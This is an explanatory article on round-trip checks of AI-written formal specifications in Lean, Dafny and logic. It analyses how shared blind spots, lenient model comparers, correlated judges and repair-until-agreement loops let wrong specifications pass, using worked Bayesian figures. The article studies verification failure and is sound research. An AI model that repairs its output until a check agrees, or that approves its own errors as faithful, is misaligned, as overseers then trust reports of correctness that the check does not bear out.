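# Shared errors when one model family both writes a formal specification and translates it back

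## What is a round-trip check, and what is a shared blind spot?

A round-trip check tests whether a formal specification expresses what its author meant. A language model translates the specification back into ordinary English, and a person or a program compares that English with the original request. If the two agree, the specification passes. Researchers use the check because language models now write many specifications, and the tools that verify programs and proofs cannot check whether a specification matches its author's intent.

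### What a verifier proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) breaks this into three steps: build a mathematical model of the program, write a formal specification of what the program should do, and prove that the model satisfies the specification. Software handles the first step and often the third, but the second has traditionally needed a human expert.

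The specification for a single function is usually a contract, made up of a precondition that must hold when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it ends. For example, a function that finds the largest number in an array might have the precondition that the array is not empty, and the postcondition that the result is in the array and is at least as large as every element. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

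The verifier does not receive the requirement, meaning the natural-language statement of what somebody wanted. A successful proof therefore shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification was the right one. Likewise, proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check that a proof establishes a formal theorem statement, but they cannot check that the statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found a clear case when they audited a textbook that their own coding agent had translated into Lean. One theorem in the book concerns matrices of any size n. The agent instead proved seven separate theorems, for n from 1 to 7, and Lean accepted all of them.

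A specification is faithful if it means the same thing as its requirement. Faithfulness is easy to test when there is already a reference formalization (a trusted specification of the same requirement), because we can compare the new specification with it in formal logic. The round-trip check is meant for the far more common case where nobody has written a reference.

Sorting is the standard example of a specification that verifies and is still wrong. The requirement is "sort the list", and the specification says only that the output is in increasing order. As Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification. It is worth seeing exactly why. Course notes on Dafny, the University of Maryland's *Sorting*, define an ordered list by cases. An empty list is ordered, and so is a list with one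 element. A longer list is ordered if its first element is no larger than its second and everything after the first element is ordered too. The empty list passes on the very first case. What the contract lacks is a second clause, which might read:

$$\forall k:\ \mathrm{count}(k, \text{input}) = \mathrm{count}(k, \text{output})$$

In words, every value occurs as often in the output as in the input. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the empty output now fails, because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. People left out this condition long before language models did. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a different incorrect program that satisfies the ordering-only postcondition by overwriting the array with the numbers 1 to n.

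### Two forms of the round trip

The check involves three roles. The formalizer is the model that turns a requirement into a specification (autoformalization). The back-translator is the model or program that turns a specification into natural language (informalization). The comparer is whatever decides whether two texts, or two specifications, mean the same thing. One model can fill several of these roles, and Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 for every step of their system that needed a model.

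The parts fit together in two ways:

```
TEXT COMPARISON
requirement -> formalizer -> specification -> back-translator -> new English text
comparer: does the new English text match the requirement?

FORMAL COMPARISON
requirement -> formalizer -> specification -> back-translator -> new English text
            -> formalizer -> second specification
comparer: are the two specifications logically equivalent?
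```

In a text comparison, the round trip ends in English. The simplest comparer is a language model that answers yes or no to whether the two texts match. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and calculates how closely the vectors align. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses a finer-grained method that looks in each text for a counterpart to every clause of the other and gives a score of up to 1.

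Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a Java routine that inserts an element into a list at a given position. If the position is valid, the inserted element must end up there. A valid position can equal the list's length, because inserting at the end is allowed. One candidate specification covered only positions below the length. Its back-translation kept the phrase "less than the list size", the comparer detected the missing case, and the candidate scored 0.525, below the cut-off of 0.6. A second candidate tested equality in a way that fails on null, Java's marker for a missing object. Its back-translation read that the element at the position "equals the inserted element", which is the natural way to put it in English, and the comparer gave it a perfect 1. Only automated tests, which ran the assertion on generated inputs, exposed the fault.

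With formal comparison, the last step does not require a judgement about English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They had a model formalize each rule, translate the result back into English and formalize that translation from scratch. A solver then searched for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the two specifications are logically equivalent. The paper calls agreement "necessary but not sufficient" for a correct result. Agreement is not strictly necessary, however, because a faithful specification can fail the check when the back-translation or the second formalization is wrong.

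A back-translator that works only from the logic of the faulty sorting specification writes "the output is in increasing order". Unlike "sort the list", this does not require the program to keep the list's elements, so a careful comparer will reject the specification. But if the back-translator recognises a familiar task and guesses the intent, it writes "sorts the list". The two English texts then agree, so the comparer cannot see from them that the logic still omits this requirement, and the specification passes.

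Formal comparison does worse when the back-translation is accurate. From "the output is in increasing order", a competent formalizer will write the same ordering clause again. The solver finds the two specifications equivalent, so the check passes even though the first specification was wrong and every later step was correct. The comparison never uses the original requirement. It tests only whether a specification keeps its meaning when translated into English and back, which a wrong specification can do as well as a right one. Amrollahi and colleagues list this problem among their limitations, describing a first formalization that drops a condition and a second that reproduces the omission from the back-translation, so that the solver reports agreement. As a partial remedy, they add a text comparison in which a small model estimates whether the original rule and its back-translation imply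 each other.

The guess "sorts the list" could help here. If the second formalizer writes both clauses, the solver will find an output that satisfies one specification and violates the other, so the check will correctly fail. But if the second formalizer omits the same clause as the first, the specifications will agree and the check will miss the error.

### Where the method came from

The case for relying on a back-translator goes back to Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, to translate 150 competition problems into Isabelle, and judged 38 of the results (25.3%) perfect. In the other direction, Codex translated 29 of 38 Isabelle statements (76%) into more or less correct English.

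The gap is smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues graded the English more leniently, assuming a human reader would supply obvious context and correct obvious mistakes, and the 38 statements came from more advanced mathematics than the competition problems. Still, *AIProver* (2026) gives a good reason to expect a difference in this direction. A formal statement includes every hypothesis, type and quantifier, so the back-translator only has to render what is there. The formalizer has to supply what the English left out, and can guess wrong without any signal.

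The easier translation can still contain errors, though. In one failure that Wu and colleagues describe, Codex produced an almost perfect version of the Central Limit Theorem but left out the assumption that the variables share the same distribution. In a text comparison, the comparer has only the English, so an omission like this gives them a wrong account of the specification.

Wu and colleagues wanted back-translation mainly to produce pairs of formal and informal statements for training a better translation model. In *Lean Workbook*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024) used it as a filter. They trained one model to translate in both directions between English and Lean, and ran it on several hundred thousand problems from an online mathematics forum. Lean compiled 205,079 of the resulting statements. The same model translated these back into English, and a second model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, judged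 whether each back-translation matched the original problem. Only 57,231 statements passed. *FMC* (2025) adopted this design and also returned failed comparisons to the formalizer as feedback for another attempt.

Ying and colleagues checked a small sample of accepted statements by hand, 95 across 16 topics, and estimated an accuracy of 93.5%, weighting each topic by its size. This figure is the share of accepted statements that were right. What matters most for a check is its false-accept rate, the share of unfaithful specifications that it passes. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many of the roughly 148,000 rejected statements were wrong, and the project's experts looked at only samples of those.

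### Three ways for a wrong specification to pass

Lean Workbook used one model as both formalizer and back-translator, and many later systems do the same or use closely related models. This can create a shared blind spot, which is an error that two steps of the check make or miss for the same reason, so that the check passes. A shared blind spot can remain even when each step starts in a fresh conversation. Sun and colleagues kept their calls to GPT-4 separate so that the comparison could not draw on any memory of the translation, but noted that the "bias inherent in the model" remained an influence.

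The worry extends to a whole model family, meaning models from one developer or one base model, with largely the same training data. Meek and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro write the back-translations and a model from OpenAI do the comparison, "to avoid correlated blind spots". *AIProver* states outright that its judge does not share the writer's blind spots because it is a different model. That is a reasonable guess, but two different models can still have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

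The purest kind of shared blind spot is a shared misconception, in which the formalizer and the back-translator misinterpret the formal language in the same way. A likely example comes from Lean Workbook, where the model often wrote the cube root of abc as `(a*b*c)^(1/3)`. Lean treats 1 and 3 here as whole numbers and rounds their quotient down to 0, so the expression means abc to the power 0, which is 1. Even after Ying and colleagues added corrected examples to the training data, the model got such cases right only about half the time. A model that writes 1/3 to mean one third will probably interpret it that way when translating back, and report a cube root. That would match the original requirement, so the comparer would miss the error.

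Copied names or wording can produce the same result without any misunderstanding. Suppose the sorting contract calls its ordering condition `Sorted`. A back-translator can reproduce the requirement's wording, "returns a sorted list", from that name alone, without working through the definition. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that their back-translations tended to repeat the names of the formal predicates verbatim. To avoid this kind of hint in another part of their system, Sun and colleagues renamed the function from `maxArray` to `foo` when they asked GPT-4 to rebuild a program from its contract.

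The last way an error can survive the check is through a lenient comparer, which accepts the back-translation even though it accurately shows the discrepancy. A hurried person might well accept "The output is in increasing order" as a match for "sort the list", and a model with the same tendencies might too. In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) reran the published evaluation of Herald, a model that formalizes mathematics in Lean. In that evaluation, a second model translates each statement back and a third compares the result with the original. The pipeline judged 97% of the translations correct, as the published evaluation had, but when Yousefzadeh and Cao checked the translations by hand, the figure was 67%. They attribute the gap to the comparing model, though the two percentages alone don't show how many of the errors had already disappeared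 in the back-translation.

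## How much should agreement raise confidence in a specification?

Passing the check is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful specifications pass more often than unfaithful ones. How strong the evidence is depends on three numbers. Let p be the prior chance that a specification is faithful, before anyone runs the check. Let a be the acceptance rate, meaning the share of faithful specifications that pass, and let r be the false-accept rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a specification is faithful once it has passed (the posterior):

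$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,r}$$

Suppose we check 1,000 specifications, with p = 0.7 and a = 0.9. Then 700 are faithful and 630 of those pass. If r is 0.05, only 15 of the 300 unfaithful ones also pass, so an accepted specification is faithful with probability 630/645, or about 0.98. If r is 0.5, 150 unfaithful ones pass and the probability drops to 0.81. If r is 0.9, 270 pass and the probability is 0.70, the same as before the check, even though the check rejects 100 specifications.

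The odds that the specification is faithful start at 7 to 3. A pass multiplies them by a/r, which is 18 in the first case, 1.8 in the second and 1 in the third.

The value of r could plausibly be as high as a. A formal comparison does not use the requirement, so r is close to a for clear, well-formed errors such as the ordering-only sorting contract. The comparison can still catch errors that come with confused logic, because a confused formula is hard to translate into English and back. Amrollahi and colleagues found that passing the comparison carried some information in their experiments on Texas law. Across all their runs, a small language-inference model judged that the English had drifted from the original rule in 16% of the cases that passed the formal comparison, against 29% of those that did not. The model's judgments are noisy, so these figures are only a rough guide.

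### Realistic values for the prior

The value p = 0.7 is roughly right for one recent system. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 198 of the results compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro then graded each Lean statement directly against the English, with no back-translation, and both approved 131. An expert checked a random sample of 70 approved statements and confirmed that 67 were faithful. Three reviewers also judged 13 of the 67 rejected statements to be faithful. Applying the expert's confirmation rate to all 131 approved statements and adding those 13 gives about 138 faithful statements out of 198, or 0.70.

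From the same counts, a is about 0.91 and r is about 0.09 for this pair of judges. But the sample of approved statements was small, and with sampling error alone, r could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.22.

Newer models probably have a higher p. Zhang and colleagues also gave the statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's own single attempts. Two other model runs, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classed only 4 as real errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted ones, so the true p for these models is unknown.

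Any check looks good when p, the share of specifications that are faithful before checking, is high. Suppose an audit finds that 95% of accepted specifications are faithful, and that the check accepts faithful specifications at a rate a of 0.9. If p was 0.7, then r, the rate at which the check accepts unfaithful specifications, is about 0.11, and the check is useful. If p was 0.9, r is about 0.43. If p was already 0.95, r is 0.9, and the check is worthless because it accepts faithful and unfaithful specifications at the same rate. The audit result is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to judge the check unless we also know p.

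A high p also makes rejections less informative. At p = 0.95, a = 0.9 and r = 0.05, two-thirds of rejected specifications are faithful.

### Shared error and chance error

An unfaithful specification can pass by luck. The back-translator might write "sorts the list" for a contract that only requires ordered output, or the comparer might overlook a missing clause, but neither mistake would happen on another run. Other errors pass every time. The cube root error probably would, because the model is likely to misread Lean's `1/3` on every run.

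Let q be the share of unfaithful specifications that always pass, and let s be the chance that any of the others passes a single run. Then:

$$r = q + (1-q)\,s$$

The shared part q includes misconceptions, as well as errors that pass through copied names or a lenient comparer if they would pass again on every run. It depends on the models that do the back-translation and the comparison as well as on the formalizer, and changing those models reduces q only as far as their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, so some overlap is likely to remain.

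*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measures a quantity similar to q for models that answer questions. Its "shared-error floor" is the chance that every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, an error that agreement cannot reveal. For a panel of four models from different developers, the floor was zero on two competition mathematics sets and 0.030 on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. These figures are shares of all questions, whereas q is a share of the errors. Shared errors may also be more common in specifications, because models can get a number wrong in many different ways, but there is often only one obvious clause for them to omit.

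### What repetition can and cannot fix

Now keep the specification fixed, run the back-translation and comparison k times, and accept only if every run passes. The share of unfaithful specifications that get through is:

$$r_k = q + (1-q)\,s^k$$

With q = 0.2 and s = 0.3, this is 0.44 with one run, 0.27 with two and 0.22 with three. From five runs onward it stays at about 0.20, because repetition removes the noise but not the shared error.

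Requiring more passes also rejects more faithful specifications. If each run rejects a faithful specification by chance one time in ten, a fraction 0.9^k of them pass all k runs. The table uses p = 0.7. Its last column gives the figure we would calculate if we observed the same 0.44 on a single run and wrongly assumed that every error passes by chance.

| Passes required | Faithful ones that pass | Unfaithful ones that pass | Chance that an accepted one is faithful | The same, assuming only chance errors |
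|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

One in five specifications that pass ten runs is unfaithful, whereas if the runs were independent, about one in 3,000 would be. A specification that passes ten runs is slightly less likely to be faithful than one that passes a single run, because the extra runs keep rejecting faithful specifications after they have stopped catching unfaithful ones. A specification that passes sixteen or more runs is less likely to be faithful than an unchecked one.

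That reversal depends on faithful specifications failing at random. If the same 10% fail every time, perhaps because a solver cannot handle them, *a* stays at 0.9 and the chance of faithfulness rises to about 0.91 and levels off.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, covers the general case, where each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check. The first few checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so later checks meet mostly errors that tend to pass, and each check adds less evidence than the one before. In one worked example, half the answers are initially correct and a wrong one passes a single check 30% of the time on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that survive five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. Han has tested the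 theory only on synthetic data, but the limit for the two-part split above, which is a special case of the theory, follows from simple algebra.

A majority vote over several runs rejects fewer faithful specifications, but it also makes whichever verdict is more likely on a single run even more likely. That helps when s = 0.3. With a more lenient comparer and s = 0.6, a vote over enough runs accepts nearly everything, and the chance that an accepted specification is faithful falls back towards 0.7. Voting lowers the attainable precision exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones (Iyengar 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). In Iyengar's data, this happened with model judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and a third of the wrong answers to them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

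The opposite rule is to accept a specification if any of k runs passes. Faithful specifications that fail one run by chance can then pass another, but every unfaithful one also gets k chances to pass. With q = 0.2 and s = 0.3, r rises from 0.44 with one run to 0.73 with three and 0.98 with ten. The chance that an accepted specification is faithful falls from 0.83 with one run to 0.76 with three and about 0.70, the prior, with ten.

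Sun and colleagues used this any-pass rule in their system, Clover. When they ran each of its six checks ten times and counted one success as a pass, the number of correct programs accepted rose from 45 to 52 out of 60. However, the back-translation check on its own rejected fewer planted errors in every category than it did with a single run. Even the single run was lenient, since GPT-4 wrote three back-translations and only one had to match.

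Sun and colleagues argue that accepting an input if any one of several tries succeeds widens the gap between right and wrong inputs, which is true if chance matches are rare enough. Suppose a faithful specification passes 30% of the time and an unfaithful one 1% of the time. Over ten independent tries, the faithful specification has a 97% chance of passing at least once, and the unfaithful one has a 10% chance. Those numbers are plausible when a solver compares two contracts, because different contracts are seldom equivalent by chance. They are much less plausible for a text comparison. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned towards acceptance when it compared descriptions, and often failed to notice missing information.

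Agreement is weaker evidence when a system repairs its output until the round trip agrees. When Amrollahi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 traffic rules, 45% passed the formal comparison at first. After up to three repair rounds, each redoing one randomly chosen step, 67% passed. Some of those repairs may have fixed real faults, but repeated attempts would produce some extra agreement even if they fixed nothing.

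### Clover's analytical model

The appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper on Clover argues mathematically that this sort of check should work. Clover compares code, a contract and a docstring (a short English description, which serves here as the requirement). Five of its six checks rebuild one of these from another. The appendix analyses a single rebuilding step, such as from contract to description.

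The check takes a contract x and a description y, draws one description y′ of x from the language model, and accepts if y′ means the same as y. Sun and colleagues treat the language model as a transfer model M, which produces each possible y′ from x with probability M(x, y′). They group descriptions with the same meaning into classes and assume that a contract can be consistent with at most one class. They also assume that, for every x, the model is more likely to produce a description from one class than from any other. They write this class as f^M(x), which we can think of as the model's usual reading of x.

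The analysis rests on two assumptions:

- **Consistency alignment.** Let c₁ be the chance that y matches the model's usual reading of x when x and y really are consistent, and let c₀ be the same chance when they are inconsistent. Sun and colleagues assume that c₁ is close to 1 and c₀ is close to 0.
- **Concentration.** If x and y are consistent and y matches the usual reading, the model produces that reading with probability at least l, for which they suggest 30%. If x and y are inconsistent and y does not match, the model produces any one meaning other than its usual reading with probability at most u, which they assume is negligible. Each bound holds with probability at least p_c, close to 1.

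Theorem 3 of the paper then bounds how often the check accepts each kind of pair. With the terms of the second bound rearranged, the result is:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{consistent}) \ge l\,p_c\,c_1$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{inconsistent}) \le c_0 + (1-c_0)\,\bigl[\,p_c\,u + (1-p_c)\,\bigr]$$

The second line has the same form as q + (1−q)·s, with c₀ replacing q as the shared part and the expression in square brackets replacing s.

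The cube root example shows how a shared misconception enters the theorem. Let x be the Lean expression that equals 1, and let y be the requirement, which asks for the cube root of abc. The two are inconsistent, but if the model usually reads x as "the cube root of abc", then y matches that reading and the pair counts towards c₀. In the proof, Sun and colleagues allow every such pair to pass. The theorem therefore assumes that shared misconceptions are rare and gives no protection against them.

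The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. With l = 0.3, c₁ = p_c = 0.95, u = 0.02 and c₀ = 0.01, the check accepts at least 27% of consistent pairs and at most 8% of inconsistent ones. If the prior is 0.7, a pass guarantees a posterior of at least 0.89. If c₀ is instead 0.2, the limit on inconsistent pairs rises to 26% and the guaranteed posterior falls to 0.71, barely above the prior. The true posterior could be higher, since these are worst-case bounds, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect that.

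The value of c₀ also depends on how the inconsistent pairs arise, which Sun and colleagues leave open. If a person made an unrelated slip in the contract, there is no particular reason to expect the model to translate the faulty contract back into the original requirement. But if the same model wrote the contract, it treated that contract as a way to express the requirement, and may well translate it back the same way. So c₀ is likely to be largest when one model does both translations. Han cites tests by Ken Tsui on 14 open models, in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after it checked its own work, although the models caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

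The theorem also assumes a perfect comparer, so it does not cover lenient comparison, and it applies to only one step at a time. Sun and colleagues do not multiply the rates for all six checks, because the checks are not independent. Their data support this. Multiplying the six acceptance rates for correct programs predicts that 59% would pass every check, but 75% did. Correct programs that pass one check tend to pass the others, and if the same is true of wrong programs, the six checks give less protection than six independent checks would.

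### How rare are shared misconceptions?

Sun and colleagues recognise that a model might misunderstand what people mean, for example by taking a sorting algorithm to be one that finds the maximum. They say only human intervention could correct such a misunderstanding, but they think "this will rarely happen" because models learn from a vast amount of human writing. They report no such case in their experiments. They also admit that Clover cannot detect an error if the docstring, contract and code all miss the same edge case.

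In that last situation, the contract may be faithful because the requirement left out the edge case. It is harder for a round trip when the requirement includes a condition, the contract omits it, and the back-translator adds it back.

The argument from human writing seems weak for errors of this kind, because people leave out the same clauses and a model trained on their work can learn to do the same. The experiments do not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues created their incorrect examples by altering 60 small textbook programs, so they measured how well Clover catches planted errors, which may not resemble GPT-4's own mistakes. They also left out examples where the code, contract and docstring all change together, including cases where all three are wrong in the same way.

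A better test would start with wrong specifications that the formalizer wrote itself. Han proposes running the check several times on each known error and counting the passes. In the simple two-part model, two runs are enough. A specification that fails the first run cannot belong to the shared part, so the share of first-run failures that pass the second run estimates s. If 44 of 100 wrong specifications pass the first run, and about 17 of the other 56 pass the second, then s is about 0.3 and q is about (0.44 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.2.

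Real errors will not divide so neatly. Han shows that five runs can hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, while fifty runs can. The test also requires people to identify many wrong specifications beforehand. With a = 0.9, raising confidence from p = 0.7 to 99% requires r to be below about 0.021. Showing with 95% confidence that r is that low would take roughly 140 of the formalizer's own errors, and the check would have to reject every one.

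## Which wrong specifications come back looking right?

Whether a wrong specification passes depends on what the later steps do with its error, which differs sharply between the two forms of the check.

In a text comparison, a wrong specification looks right only if the back-translator misdescribes it or the comparer overlooks the difference. A misdescription hides the formalizer's error only if it brings the text closer to the requirement, and most would not. If a sorting contract lacks the clause that preserves the elements, and the back-translator also writes "decreasing" for "increasing", the mismatch grows. Misdescriptions that hide the error would be rare if mistakes were random, but most requirements describe the ordinary version of a task, and a model that guesses instead of reading the specification will usually guess that version.

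One mistake is enough for a wrong specification to pass a formal comparison, as with the ordering-only sorting contract. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a paper on why a Lean proof may not show that the English proof behind it is correct, gives a more obvious example. Suppose a model formalizes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead of "there are infinitely many odd numbers". Lean compiles the result, and if the later steps are accurate, it also passes the formal comparison, although anyone who compared the two English sentences would see the error at once.

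### Stable but wrong

We can treat the back-translation and the second formalization as one loop, which takes a specification F into English and back to a new specification G(F). The formal comparison passes F when

$$G(F) \equiv F$$

that is, when F is a fixed point of the loop. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the loop can settle on a "semantically different fixed point", which does not express the requirement.

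A formal comparison therefore tests the back-translator and the second formalizer directly. A failure is only an indirect warning about the first formalizer, because hard inputs tend to cause errors at every step. A dropped condition gives no such warning, because it leaves a shorter formula that is easier to translate than the correct one and so probably more likely to pass. Specifications with this error could even pass more often than faithful ones, in which case a pass would be weak evidence against the specification.

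The table follows a dropped condition through both forms of the check.

| Back-translator | Second formalizer | Text comparison | Formal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the specification accurately | Translates accurately | Fails, if the comparer notices the gap | Passes |
| Puts the missing condition back | Includes the condition | Passes | Fails |
| Puts the missing condition back | Drops it again | Passes | Passes |

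The first two rows suggest requiring both the text comparison and the formal comparison, since each catches errors the other misses. Suppose the back-translator restores the missing condition 30% of the time, the comparer overlooks a visible gap 20% of the time, and the second formalizer drops a stated condition 20% of the time but otherwise translates accurately. Then 44% of these wrong specifications pass the text comparison, 76% pass the formal comparison, and only 20% pass both. But if the second formalizer always repeats the first one's error, all of them pass the formal comparison, so requiring both still lets 44% through, the same as the text comparison alone.

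Logical equivalence can also be too easy to satisfy for theorem statements. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) discusses the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. That is, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If a formalizer swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because we can choose x = y.

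Suppose the back-translator recognises the theorem and writes "attains its maximum", and the second formalizer then states it correctly. The comparison ought to fail, but a strong enough prover will certify a match. Both statements are provable, and any two provable statements are logically equivalent, since each is true whether or not we assume the other. Whether the check catches the error then depends on whether the prover finds the harder proof in time, not on what the statements mean. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful specification as one that is provably equivalent to an accepted formalization, so the swapped statement would qualify. Contracts and legal rules mostly avoid this problem because their formulas are true in some situations and false in others, so a solver can look for a situation where one formula is true and the other false.

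### A subtraction that passes every step

The next example passes both forms of the check. The requirement is "return the balance minus the withdrawal", and the formalizer writes this Lean statement about a function called `withdraw`:

```
theorem withdraw_spec (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    withdraw balance withdrawal = balance - withdrawal
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so 5 − 7 needs an answer, and Lean defines it as 0. Lean's language reference describes the operation as "truncated at 0" and includes 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers*, a documentation page for Lean's main mathematics library, mathlib, calls this 0 a "garbage value" and offers a version of subtraction that can indicate when there is no answer.

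A customer who has 5 and withdraws 7 should end up at −2. The specification requires 0, so it writes off a debt of 2. The error then goes through the check as follows:

1. The formalizer chooses `Nat`, perhaps because amounts of money look like whole numbers, and Lean accepts the statement.
2. The back-translator reads `balance - withdrawal` and writes "returns the balance minus the withdrawal".
3. The comparer sees two sentences that are practically identical and accepts. A careful human who saw only those sentences would accept too.
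4. In a formal comparison, the second formalizer receives practically the same sentence as the first one did. If it is the same model, it will probably write the same formula, and the solver will find that the formula is equivalent to itself.

By the last step, the formal comparison amounts to asking one model the same question twice.

The back-translator may have taken Lean's minus sign for ordinary subtraction, or it may have interpreted the sign correctly and left out the rule because English speakers say "minus" either way. A model could correctly answer that 5 − 7 is 0 for natural numbers and still write the misleading sentence, so testing it on Lean's conventions beforehand would not establish whether its back-translations are safe. The wording "the balance minus the withdrawal, or zero if the withdrawal is larger" would expose the error.

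The choice of type also undermines other checks on the program. For example, someone might want to prove that the balance never falls below zero, but any program with return type `Nat` satisfies this, however badly it handles overdrafts.

The usual fix is to convert to integers. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one user calls 0 − 1 = 0 a common beginner's "gotcha", and another explains that converting either number to an integer before subtracting gives the ordinary answer. Converting after subtracting doesn't help, because it only turns the natural number 0 into the integer 0. All of these versions can be translated into English as "balance minus withdrawal".

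### Other conventions that English hides

Division has the same problem. In Lean, 5 / 0 is 0 for natural numbers, and the remainder of 5 divided by 0 is 5. A specification might define an average as the total divided by the number of items. For an empty list, it then requires the answer 0, though the author may have wanted an error. A translation back to "the total divided by the number of items" wouldn't reveal the difference, because those words fit both outcomes.

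Ranges often leave out their upper end. Lean's function for checking a property of every number below a bound excludes the bound itself, and a loop with bound 5 visits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the author wanted 1 to n, the specification covers 0 to n − 1, and a back-translator can describe it as "every number up to n", which in English may or may not include n. This error doesn't always change the answer. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about choosing numbers from 1 to 100 with no two consecutive, which a formalizer had stated for 0 to 99. The number of ways to choose is the same, because shifting every number by one keeps neighbours next to each other. The shift would change a sum, because the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 and those from 0 to 99 add up to 4,950.

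Definitions can also contain silent default values. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* examines Lean code meant to pick a natural number n for which the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so the code sets n to 0 by default. A back-translator that writes "let n be a number for which the equation has no solution" hides the default and describes a number that does not exist.

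A translation can hide an error by leaving out the range of values a condition covers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean led by Google DeepMind, once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient at every natural-number position to be odd. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The faulty definition could naturally be translated back as "all coefficients are odd", which is also what the author intended. The corrected definition applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the degree.

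When no object meets a definition or hypothesis, any theorem that assumes it is vacuously true, because there are no cases in which it could fail. Wang and colleagues give an example with n distinct positive integers. The formalizer wrote that for all positions i and j, i ≠ j *and* aᵢ ≠ aⱼ, when it should have written that *if* i ≠ j, *then* aᵢ ≠ aⱼ. The faulty version covers all pairs, including i = j = 1, so it requires 1 ≠ 1. Nothing satisfies that, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A back-translator that recognises the pattern will write "distinct positive integers", which matches the requirement.

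A successful proof can make a faulty statement look even better. *Formal Conjectures* reports regularly running automated provers on its collection to look for both proofs and disproofs. Most of the results expose a faulty statement instead of solving the problem.

### When the requirement itself is unclear

All of these examples start from a reasonably clear requirement. If a requirement is ambiguous, a careful human could also choose the wrong meaning, so a blind spot shared by the models is the wrong explanation for the error.

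Mohammad and Sheikh count a formalization of the extreme value theorem as unfaithful if it omits the condition that the compact set is not empty, because an empty set contains no point at which a function could attain its maximum. The English statement doesn't mention this condition because mathematicians take it for granted. A translator who follows the wording will leave it out, and an accurate back-translation will then match the original statement word for word, since both omit the condition.

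*Formal Conjectures* sorts these cases by where the error began. Its maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 (87%), the English was accurate and explicit, but the translation was wrong. In 23 (8%), the English was accurate but left out a detail, such as a restriction to sufficiently large N. In the other 16 (5%), the English did not match what its author intended. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that translates mathematical literature into Lean, similarly distinguishes mistakes in the source, conventions that the source leaves implicit, and incorrect translations.

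Unclear wording is probably more common in requirements written outside published mathematics, because fewer readers have checked them. Even a clear sentence can have several acceptable formalizations. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three for "every student passed some exam". One treats exams as objects, another treats "passed some exam" as a single property of students, and the third adds grades. Unless someone fixes the vocabulary in advance, a solver cannot match these versions, and a formal comparison may reject a good specification.

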